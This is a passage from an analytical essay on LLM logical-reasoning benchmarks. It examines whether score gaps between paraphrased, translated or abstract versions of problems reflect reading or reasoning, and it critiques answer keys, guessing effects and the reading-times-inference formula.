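| A game that sells over a million copies gets into the Top 10. Zelda sold over a million. Is it in the Top 10? | Selling over a million copies is necessary for a game not to be left out of the Top 10 | True | False |
| A boy is the son of the only son of V's grandfather. How is he related to V? | He is the son of the only son of V's great-grandfather's only grandson | Brother | Son |
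| Two men set off in opposite directions. After each kilometre, one turns left and the other right. When do they first meet? | The story doesn't mention that they set off in opposite directions | 3 km | 4 km |

In the first problem, the rewrite turned "if" into "only if". A game now needs a million sales to get in, but a game with a million sales may still be left out. The conclusion therefore doesn't follow, and GPT-5 was right, but Borah and colleagues describe its answer as a failure to understand the direction of the implication.

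In the family puzzle, the rules allow "great-grandfather's only son" as a substitute for "grandfather", but GPT-4o wrote "only grandson", which stands for "father". The boy is therefore the son of V's father's only son. If V is a man, he is that only son, and the boy is his son, as GPT-5 answered. In the third problem, GPT-5 had to guess the starting directions and assumed that both men began by walking north. Only the fourth error, in a number series, was clearly GPT-5's own. It correctly found that the missing number was 31, but then gave the number that would come after the end of the series.

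Four errors can't show how common such faults are in the benchmark, but the checks were weaker than they sound. Prover9 compares formulas, so it can't detect an English sentence that doesn't match its formula. The formulas started from FOLIO, and *HyperLogic* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit that found 42.5% of FOLIO's formalisations incorrect. Even in the paper's main example, the new sentence isn't equivalent to the original. "Humans are mammals" becomes, roughly, "It is false that if something is not an animal, then some human is not a mammal". Under the textbook reading of "if", denying an "if" sentence means accepting its first part, so the new version also implies that something is not an animal.

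Two students averaged up to 99% on both the original and the rewritten questions. If the set contains many problems like the one about Zelda, they must have done this by working out what the writer meant.

### When a rewrite adds reasoning

Even a rewrite that preserves the logic exactly may test more than reading. One route in LogiQAte goes 5 km north and 3 km east. In the rewritten version it goes 6 km north, 4 km east, 6 km south, 3 km east, 4 km west and 5 km north. The destination is the same, but the model has to add up six moves instead of two, so it could understand every word and still lose track of the position.

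The same is true of the family puzzles. To replace "great-grandfather's only grandson" with "father", the reader has to work out the relationship before starting on the main puzzle. o4-mini's scores fell from 69% to 59% and then 41% as the descriptions got longer, as they would if each extra relation were another chance to make a mistake. In the number series, the reader first has to decode the planets.

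The logic task comes closest to pure paraphrase, but a reader who removes four layers of negation applies the same laws of logic that an inference problem tests. There is no sharp line between reading and reasoning. Most people would count understanding "only if" as reading, but few would say the same of untangling "it is not the case that the absence of".

Two controls would help to separate the causes. One is to ask the model to explain a single rewritten premise in plain words. The other is to compare each rewritten problem with a plainly worded one that needs the same number of steps, such as a route with six moves and no detours. If the model did equally badly on both versions, the wording would not be the cause.

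Borah and colleagues looked for another cause in Llama 3.1 8B, using a method that estimates from a model's word probabilities whether a text was in its training data. The method found stronger signs of this for the rewritten puzzles than for the originals, which they attribute to the model relying more on memory. But GPT-4o rewrote the puzzles for this benchmark, so Llama can't have memorised the new versions. The method was probably responding to some other property of the text, such as its repetitive phrasing.

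### "Only if", "as long as" and "unless" in Chinese

A translation is also a paraphrase, and a model that reasons well in English may not recognise the same argument in Chinese. *ChLogic* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this with problems built from the same formal templates in both languages.

Chinese usually marks a condition with a pair of words, one in each half of the sentence. Two of these pairs look alike but reverse the logic.

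| Chinese | English | Logical form |
|---|---|---|
| *zhǐyào* A, *jiù* B (只要 … 就) | As long as A, B | if A, then B |
| *zhǐyǒu* A, *cái* B (只有 … 才) | Only if A, B | if B, then A |
| *chúfēi* A, *fǒuzé* B (除非 … 否则) | Unless A, B | if not A, then B |

The Chinese words *zhǐyǒu* ("only if") and *zhǐyào* ("as long as") differ by one character but support different inferences. Suppose Xiao Wang took an exam. If people can take it *zhǐyǒu* they register, he must have registered, but if they can take it *zhǐyào* they register, he may have got in some other way. *Chúfēi* means "unless" when *fǒuzé* ("otherwise") follows it and "only if" when *cái* does.

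ChLogic has 60 general templates, such as modus tollens and common fallacies, and 40 difficult ones based on logic textbooks. Each template has 50 problems on different subjects, for a total of 3,000 general and 2,000 difficult problems. DeepSeek-V3 wrote each problem in English and in five kinds of Chinese: standard, natural written, colloquial, phrased as a rhetorical question, and "perturbed" with distractions or unusual word order. Another 1,500 problems exist only in Chinese and test features such as irony and omitted subjects.

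The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the seven models.

| Model and set | English | Standard | Written | Colloquial | Rhetorical | Perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, general | 98.4 | 90.5 | 80.1 | 80.7 | 68.7 | 78.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, general | 99.1 | 95.7 | 93.3 | 95.7 | 93.5 | 97.0 |
| Ministral-8B, general | 92.0 | 79.8 | 82.4 | 79.2 | 70.6 | 84.2 |
| GLM-5.1, general | 98.3 | 92.6 | 84.6 | 84.9 | 78.9 | 83.2 |
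| Qwen3-8B, difficult | 80.5 | 52.5 | 61.6 | 59.5 | 34.0 | 56.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, difficult | 96.1 | 83.1 | 87.8 | 86.2 | 69.4 | 85.2 |
| Ministral-8B, difficult | 68.6 | 64.6 | 77.1 | 72.4 | 49.3 | 72.6 |
| GLM-5.1, difficult | 84.7 | 81.0 | 82.5 | 78.7 | 52.3 | 78.1 |

On the general problems, every model, including those from Chinese companies, did best in English. On the difficult problems, rhetorical questions caused the most trouble, and only Ministral-8B did better in some kinds of Chinese (three of the five) than in English.

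### What the Chinese scores measure

The answer to 78.3% of the general problems is "yes". Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, answered "yes" every time and so scored 78.3% in both languages and every style. GLM-5.1's 78.9% on rhetorical questions is therefore hardly better than the score from always answering "yes" without reading the problems.

Zhou and colleagues print one problem in all its versions. In the standard Chinese version, the premises are that if Li Ming read the question carefully, he passed the exam, and that he passed. The conclusion is that he read the question carefully. This argument is invalid, so the answer is "no". The rhetorical version omits the "if" premise and consists only of the question of whether his passing doesn't show that he read the question carefully. The answer stays the same here because the argument is invalid with or without that premise, but if a valid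 argument lost its rule, the conclusion would no longer follow and the answer key would be wrong. The two sets contain 30,000 versions. In the last round of review, the human reviewers revised 100 items by hand and rejected none.

The answer format adds to the confusion. The prompt allowed only "yes", "no" or "unknown", and defined "unknown" to mean that the facts don't settle the conclusion. That describes Li Ming's case quite well, but "unknown" is never correct in these two sets. The Chinese-only set has a question with the same logical form, whether Xiao Wang registered under the *zhǐyào* rule, and its answer is "not necessarily". On the difficult rhetorical questions, Qwen3-8B scored 34.0%, less than it would have got by always answering "yes" (55%) or always "no" (45%). Many of its answers may have been "unknown". A Chinese speaker can also say "yes" to agree with a negative question,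 which would make "yes" mean that the conclusion does not follow.

The results for standard Chinese are more convincing because the models also tried those problems after DeepSeek-V3 had translated them back into English.

| Model | General, Chinese | General, translated back | Difficult, Chinese | Difficult, translated back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.5 | 99.1 | 52.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.7 | 99.3 | 83.1 | 79.0 |
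| Ministral-8B | 79.8 | 91.2 | 64.6 | 67.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 92.6 | 97.7 | 81.0 | 63.0 |

On the general problems, scores returned almost to the level of the original English. Unless the translator repaired the text, the Chinese must usually have contained the information needed, and most of the models' loss there came from how they handled Chinese. The results on the difficult problems were less clear. GLM-5.1 lost 18 points, which suggests that some of the translations spoiled the logic, as happened with a few syllogisms in the shared task. Zhou and colleagues didn't translate the rhetorical versions back, although doing so would have been a good way to find missing premises.

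Some of the gap may also come from a preference for one answer. Ministral-8B's score on laws of equivalence, where the answer is always "yes", fell from 94.7% in English to 23.6% in standard Chinese. Its score on fallacies, where the answer is always "no", rose from 73.3% to 94.8%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the Chinese wording makes fallacies more obvious. A greater tendency to answer "no" in Chinese would at least partly explain both changes.

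A single phrase sometimes seems to determine the result. On problems with an exclusive "or" (one or the other but not both), Qwen3-8B scored 100% in English, 4% in standard Chinese and 100% in colloquial Chinese. GLM-5.1 scored 92%, 38% and 100%. An awkward phrase in the standard Chinese version would produce this pattern, whereas a general weakness in Chinese would also lower the colloquial scores. Since all 50 problems from a template share their logic and probably much of their wording, the 3,000 problems in the general set provide less evidence than 3,000 independent problems would.

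The results also give little evidence that the Chinese words for "only if" and "as long as" were the main obstacle. Translating the Chinese-only problems about condition markers into English left Qwen3-32B's score at 60%, raised GLM-5.1's from 60% to 78%, and lowered Qwen3-8B's from 78% to 62%.

### New numbers and irrelevant sentences

The best-known earlier test of this kind, *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), turned school arithmetic word problems into templates and filled them with different names and numbers. The models of the time did worse on the new versions, especially when the numbers changed. They did much worse when a problem also contained an irrelevant remark, with drops of up to 65%. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of the last day's kiwis are smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five, although their size doesn't affect how many kiwis he has.

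Changing the numbers in a word problem is a poor test of reading, because it leaves the sentences otherwise unchanged and can make the arithmetic harder. Adding an irrelevant remark is a better test, but it makes the problem longer and can reasonably be misunderstood. People who write word problems rarely mention a number for no reason, so a reader might think that the small kiwis should not be counted.

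*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility in LLM Math* (2026) describes a way to test both objections. It pairs each irrelevant remark with a filler remark of the same length that contains the same number but doesn't suggest any calculation. If a model solves the problem with the filler but fails with the original remark, the cause must be how it interprets the sentence. Padding ordinary problems with harmless text lowered accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points when models answered directly and 1.6 when they reasoned step by step, so length alone has little effect.

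In *Do Large Language Models Understand Logic or Just Mimick Context?*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) kept the words and changed the logic, the opposite of paraphrasing. They told Llama 2 and Qwen models that "and" and "or" had swapped meanings, and models of every size rarely adapted. Yan and colleagues conclude that the models didn't understand logical rules, but habit is an equally good explanation, since a person who had to use "and" for "or" for hours would also make mistakes.

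### Making Chinese problems harder

LLMEval-Logic, which LLMEval released in 2026, starts from prose instead of a formula. People first wrote problems in Chinese about everyday situations, such as roommates arranging a schedule, then translated them into formulas so that Z3 could check the answers. A team of AI agents then rewrote the problems that models solved easily, adding irrelevant facts, extra branches and hypothetical changes, and referring to the same person by several names. Of these changes, only the use of several names is strictly a paraphrase.

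Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 74.0% of the original problems and 37.5% of the hardened ones. Much of the drop comes from the scoring rule, because a hardened problem has about five questions and counts as solved only if all the answers are right. Gemini got 76.0% of the individual questions right, slightly more than its score on the original problems. The rewriting still had some effect, because the agents had chosen problems on which models were scoring above average.

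The later version, HyperLogic, shows the same thing with stronger models.

| Model | Original problems | Hardened, single questions | Hardened, every question right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.8% | 92.6% | 77.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 86.5% | 88.9% | 74.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 88.6% | 81.6% | 57.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.3% | 67.2% | 45.6% |

The two best models were no less accurate on single questions after the rewriting. The other models lost accuracy, though GLM-5.3 reached its output limit without answering in 99 of 585 runs.

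Zhang and colleagues had another model sort the errors. In 50% to 64% of each model's errors, the model missed a case or included one that the rules exclude, and in only 12% to 26% it misread a rule or condition. By this count, misreading would affect about 1.5% of all questions for GPT-5.6 Sol. That estimate may be too low, because a model can also include an excluded case when it overlooks a sentence.

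Irrelevant facts don't seem to lower these models' accuracy much either. On a still harder set, where they could write and run programs, the seven models averaged 37.5% on questions with distracting premises and 35.6% overall. They averaged only 15.3% on questions that required finding a minimal set of rules that contradict each other, which takes a long search even when the wording is clear.

The best models looked like weaker readers when they helped make the answer key. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each translated every problem into a formal model, and a human expert reviewed the results with an AI assistant. Even where the two models' answers agreed, both translations needed correcting for 27.0% of the questions, and the text was ambiguous for another 14.3%. The stories average about 3,300 Chinese characters in the easier hardened set and 8,700 in the harder one, so a translation can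 go wrong in many places. But GPT-5.6 Sol answered most questions in the easier set correctly when it worked directly from the Chinese, so a faulty translation doesn't always mean the model would have misunderstood the story.

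## What a gap between two versions can show

In each of the nine attempts to keep text understanding out of reasoning scores, researchers hold something fixed, change something else and compare the scores.

| Case | Held fixed | Changed | What a gap would show | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (LogiQA, ReClor) | Question and options | The passage disappears | The model uses the passage | It recognises a memorised question by its passage |
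| ContextHub | Formula | Strings and symbols become prose | Trouble getting the logic out of the text | Stories that don't match their formulas |
| IsoSci | Type of solution | The science | A missing fact or formula | Scattered gains, and calculations that differ |
| Syllogisms | Logical form | Believability of the conclusion | Belief bias | A general preference for "valid" or "invalid" |
| SemEval-2026 Task 11 | The task and its rules | Validity and plausibility | A content effect | Chance, since one error can make a gap |
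| LogicSkills | Formula and grammar | Real words become nonce words, or the task changes | Use of word meanings, or one weak skill | Tasks that differ in difficulty and answer format |
| Mystery-Zebra | The grid and its clues | The items in the grid | Recall of a published answer | Reworded clues that allow a second solution |
| LingOly-TOO | Examples and grammatical rules | Spelling | Prior knowledge of the language | Odd spelling that is harder for anyone |
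| LogiQAte and ChLogic | Subject and intended logic | Sentences, or the language | Trouble with a particular wording | Rewrites that add steps or change the meaning |

A gap shows that some difference between the versions affects the score. To identify which one, researchers have to rule out all the others. Abdaljalil and colleagues write that a gap between two paired science problems "must be attributed to missing knowledge", but this follows only if the problems differ in nothing else.

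### One model, three results

Three of these comparisons include GPT-4o, and its results seem to contradict one another. On ContextHub's second level, it scored 98.5 with strings and 68.3 with prose, so it did much better without subject matter. In LogicSkills, it judged validity about equally well in English (85%) and in nonce words (87%). In LingOly-TOO, altered spelling cut its score from 31.4% to 15.6%.

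Messick's 1995 article *Validity of Psychological Assessment* divides construct-irrelevant variance into difficulty and easiness. Irrelevant difficulty lowers scores, for example when a test of subject knowledge demands too much reading, while irrelevant easiness raises them, for example when some pupils already know the passage in a reading test. Rewriting a problem can remove or add either kind, and the gap between scores on the two versions is the net result of these changes.

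Switching from ContextHub's prose to its strings removes a lot of difficulty, because models no longer have to deal with the grammar or the faulty stories. It takes away less that would help them, since Hua and colleagues had tried to screen out questions that common knowledge could answer. GPT-4o therefore did better on the strings. The smaller LLaMA-3.1-8B was much worse at formulas, so the notation was probably difficult in itself, and that model did better on the prose.

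LogicSkills keeps the grammar and replaces only words that gave the models little to recall, so the models lost little help. But in LingOly-TOO, the original spelling lets a model use what it knows of Welsh or Finnish. Respelling the words removes that help and also makes them look odd, and both changes lower the score.

If this explanation is right, replacing the nouns and verbs in ContextHub's stories with nonsense should leave GPT-4o's scores close to its prose scores.

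The absence of a gap can also mislead, because content can make some problems easier and others harder, and these effects can cancel out. When Qwen3-14B answered immediately, it accepted 97.3% of valid syllogisms with believable conclusions and 60.9% of those with unbelievable ones, an average of 79.1%. If it had also accepted 79% of the same arguments with letters in place of words, comparing the two versions would have shown no content effect, even though believability changed its acceptance rate by 36 percentage points. Researchers can avoid this by separating contextual problems where knowledge should help from those where it should hurt, as the syllogism studies do.

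### A comparison group that can already read

Schools have a similar problem when pupils still learning English take mathematics tests in English. Abedi and Lord studied simplified wording in such tests in 2001. Sato, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2010), in *Accommodations for English Language Learner Students*, cite this work as evidence that a test question's language can be simplified without changing the mathematics. They then ran a larger comparison, with Abedi as an adviser.

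According to Education Week (2010), WestEd randomly assigned pupils within each class either the original or the simplified questions. The simpler wording helped English learners most, other pupils with weak English skills less, and pupils with good English skills hardly at all. *Accommodations for English Language Learner Students*, WestEd's summary of the study, reports that the rewording didn't change the mathematics the questions tested.

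This result is convincing because only the weaker readers improved, as one would expect if reading had been the obstacle. If the simplified questions had accidentally contained easier mathematics, the pupils with good English should have improved too, unless they were already getting almost everything right.

Most of the nine cases have no such group. ContextHub includes weaker and stronger models, but the stronger ones are probably better at both reading and inference, so comparing them doesn't separate the two. LingOly-TOO comes closest, because it tested people who didn't know the languages and compared widely spoken languages with rarely spoken ones.

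Researchers could take two copies of a model, train one on reading exercises that involve little logic, and give both copies the abstract and contextual versions of a benchmark. If the trained copy improved only on the contextual version, poor reading had probably been lowering its score on that version. Yu and colleagues gave RoBERTa extra training on reading exams, but they couldn't make this comparison because ReClor has no abstract version.

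For *Measuring what Matters*, 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks, mostly between 2020 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and only 16.0% used error estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate, because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

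The review recommends measuring the parts of a composite skill separately, and 61.2% of the benchmarks had defined their subject as a composite. Its worked example is GSM8K, a set of school word problems whose makers attribute the difficulty to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning. The review suggests rating how much each problem demands of each skill, and accepting an expression as the answer so that arithmetic mistakes don't affect the score. It considers GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, but recommends more clarity when people use the scores as evidence of logical reasoning.

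Another recommendation is to verify every item, especially in large or automatically generated sets. Verification would have helped most with the nine cases. Language models wrote or rewrote the problems in ContextHub, IsoSci, LogiQAte and ChLogic, and in all four the rewriting changed some problems or left wrong answers in the key.

### Reading times inference

One might try to split a score into a part for reading and a part for inference. Suppose that a model has to read a problem correctly and then reason correctly, that it always reads strings correctly, and that its failures at the two steps are independent. Then

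score in prose = R × I

score in strings = I

where R is the chance of reading the prose correctly and I is the chance of inferring correctly. Dividing the first score by the second gives R, the reading factor. The table does this for GPT-4o's deductive scores on ContextHub's problems about culture.

| Level | Strings | Culture | Difference | Reading factor | Reading factor, corrected for guessing |
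|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.00 | 88.04 | 12.0 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 98.50 | 69.23 | 29.3 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 91.65 | 52.30 | 39.4 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 83.51 | 46.93 | 36.6 | 0.56 | 0.27 |

Taken literally, the reading factors mean that GPT-4o misread 12% of the stories at level 1 and 44% at level 4. But the same calculation gives LLaMA-3.1-8B factors between 1.07 and 1.31, which would mean it read more than 100% of the stories correctly. These impossible results arise because the formula doesn't account for anything in the prose that helps a model.

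The simple factor also ignores lucky guesses. A model that misreads a story may still answer correctly, so a model that understood nothing would score well above zero. The corrected factor in the last column assumes that such a model would score 33.3, as it would by always giving the same answer, and subtracts this from both scores before dividing. Between levels 3 and 4, the difference shrinks, the simple factor hardly changes and the corrected factor falls, so we can't say whether GPT-4o's reading got worse.

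The correction depends on how the model guesses. If "True" and "N/A" are equally common, choosing between them at random gives a score of 50. GPT-4o scored below 50 at level 4, so correcting for this kind of guessing would make its reading factor negative.

F1 scores cause a further problem because they depend on which wrong answers a model gives, as well as how many. For example, a model might be given 100 problems, half with the answer "True" and half with "N/A", and get all the "N/A" problems and 25 of the "True" ones right. If it answers "N/A" to the other 25, its average F1 is 73.3. If it answers "False" to them, its average F1 is 83.3, although the number of correct answers is the same. Part of a change in the reading factor could therefore come from a change in the kind of wrong answer.

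A perfect score can also hide differences. At level 1, GPT-4o's perfect score in strings comes from only 50 problems, and a model with a true accuracy of 94% would get all 50 right about one time in 20. If GPT-4o's true accuracy were 94%, its reading factor would be 0.94 instead of 0.88. Its prose score is also uncertain by about nine points either way. If a model scored 100 in both versions, its factor would be 1, but harder stories might still reveal a weakness in reading.

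Faulty stories lower the factor even for a model that reads and reasons perfectly. If a careful reader would reject the answer key for one story in five, that model would get a factor of only about 0.8. Two of the eight printed stories have this fault, so faulty answer keys could account for a good part of the loss.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because long, complicated problems are harder both to read and to solve. Suppose a model reads and reasons perfectly on half of the problems, but has only a 50% chance of success at each step on the other half. It averages 75% on both reading and inference, which multiply to 56%, but it would solve 62.5% of the problems (the average of 100% and 25%). Dividing that overall score by the 75% for inference gives a reading factor of 0.83, which is higher than the true value of 0.75.

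LogicSkills tests the formula more directly because it measures one kind of reading, translation, separately. GPT-4o translated 72% of single English sentences correctly. The validity problems have three to five premises, so if the model had to translate every premise correctly before drawing a conclusion, it would succeed on at most 37% of them (0.72³), even with perfect inference. It solved 85%. Rabern and colleagues also taught a small model to translate almost perfectly. Under the formula, its validity score should have risen a lot, but it hardly changed. So translation scores don't measure the reading these models do when they answer in English.

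The formula fits solver pipelines best. The solver makes no inference errors, so I is 1 and the score depends on the translation. Even then, R is not quite the share of problems translated correctly, because a mistranslated invalid argument is usually still invalid.

### Can reading and reasoning be separated?

Researchers who build paired versions assume, with good reason, that they can fix a logical form and vary the text around it. A solver can establish that a conclusion follows from a set of formulas without knowing what they are about. A careful design can also balance the text. In 1983, Evans and colleagues used the same premises and the same conclusions in valid and invalid arguments, so nobody could judge validity from the premises or the conclusion alone. Logical reasoning and text understanding can also change separately in a single model, as the training experiment in LogicSkills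 showed for translation and validity.

The opposing view is that a reader can't find the logical form without reasoning. Take this argument:

- Anna thanked Maria because she had fixed the tap.
- Whoever fixed the tap owns a wrench.
- Therefore, Maria owns a wrench.

The argument is valid if "she" is Maria and invalid if "she" is Anna. The grammar allows both readings. Readers choose Maria because they know that people give thanks for favours, so they need world knowledge and an inference before they can assess the argument's form. When a benchmark maker writes a story from a formula, the writer already knows the form, but the reader still has to infer what the writer meant. This caused trouble with Mystery-Zebra's clue that one house is "to the right of" another and with the shared task's sentence "It is not true that any flower is a plant".

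A benchmark maker can answer this objection by using only sentences with one clear reading. Rabern and colleagues did so by generating their English from a small grammar, which they acknowledge leaves out many of the difficulties of natural language. Messick calls this construct underrepresentation, meaning that a test is too narrow for what it is meant to measure. The narrowness matters little when testing whether a model can apply modus tollens, but it matters a good deal when testing whether the model can reason from a contract.

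Comparing many benchmarks has not settled the question. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks. If reasoning, knowledge and comprehension were clearly distinct abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more alike than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do, but often they didn't. Of the four kinds of capability in the study, only summarisation was clearly distinct from the others.

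Desai and colleagues also analyzed answers to individual questions, using a statistical model in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between a language model's ability and the question's difficulty. For each pair of benchmarks, they gave every language model either one ability score for both or a separate score for each, and tested how well each method predicted answers they had held back. They measured this with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher predicted chance of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one.

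| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from using two abilities |
|---|---|
| Two knowledge benchmarks | 0.002 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
| Two reasoning benchmarks | 0.016 |
| One on refusing harmful requests, one on refusing harmless ones | 0.062 |

The last row shows that the method can detect two different traits. But adding a second ability score helped slightly less for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark than for two reasoning benchmarks.

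Correlated scores don't show that reasoning and knowledge are the same ability. Among children aged five to fifteen, reading and arithmetic improve together, and a single score would predict both quite well, yet some children read well and can't subtract. The models in the study range from half a billion to 685 billion parameters, and larger models tend to be better at most things. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that a general ability may explain the correlations, and suggest removing its effect statistically in future work. Their results do show that we can learn little about a model's reasoning in particular from its rank on a reasoning benchmark.

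They also found that, among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared answer format predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. For example, a multiple-choice benchmark about refusing harmful requests ranked models more like other multiple-choice benchmarks than like refusal benchmarks with free-form answers. Researchers who compare a reading task with an inference task, as in LogicSkills, should therefore use the same answer format for both where they can.

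Whether a score should exclude reading depends on what the score is for. Messick calls the question of what counts as irrelevant "tricky and contentious". In his example, skill in explaining mathematical ideas may be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but American mathematics teachers had adopted a broader goal, "mathematical power", that includes it. Similarly, if a job requires both reading and subject knowledge, a test meant to predict success in that job should include both. Hua and colleagues partly accept this argument, saying that abstract problems don't fully capture how useful a model is in practice.

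A model might check applications for a grant open to people who "have not received other funding". If an applicant has a student loan, the model has to decide whether the loan counts as funding. That decision requires reading the rule, knowledge of loans and reasoning about the rule's purpose, and assigning it to only one of these would be artificial. An employer choosing between models would want to know how many applications each one decides correctly under the rules as written.

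Separate scores would still help the employer improve the results. If the model mostly misreads the rules, plainer wording might help, as it helped the pupils learning English. If it reads them correctly but loses track of how several conditions combine, a solver could combine them instead.
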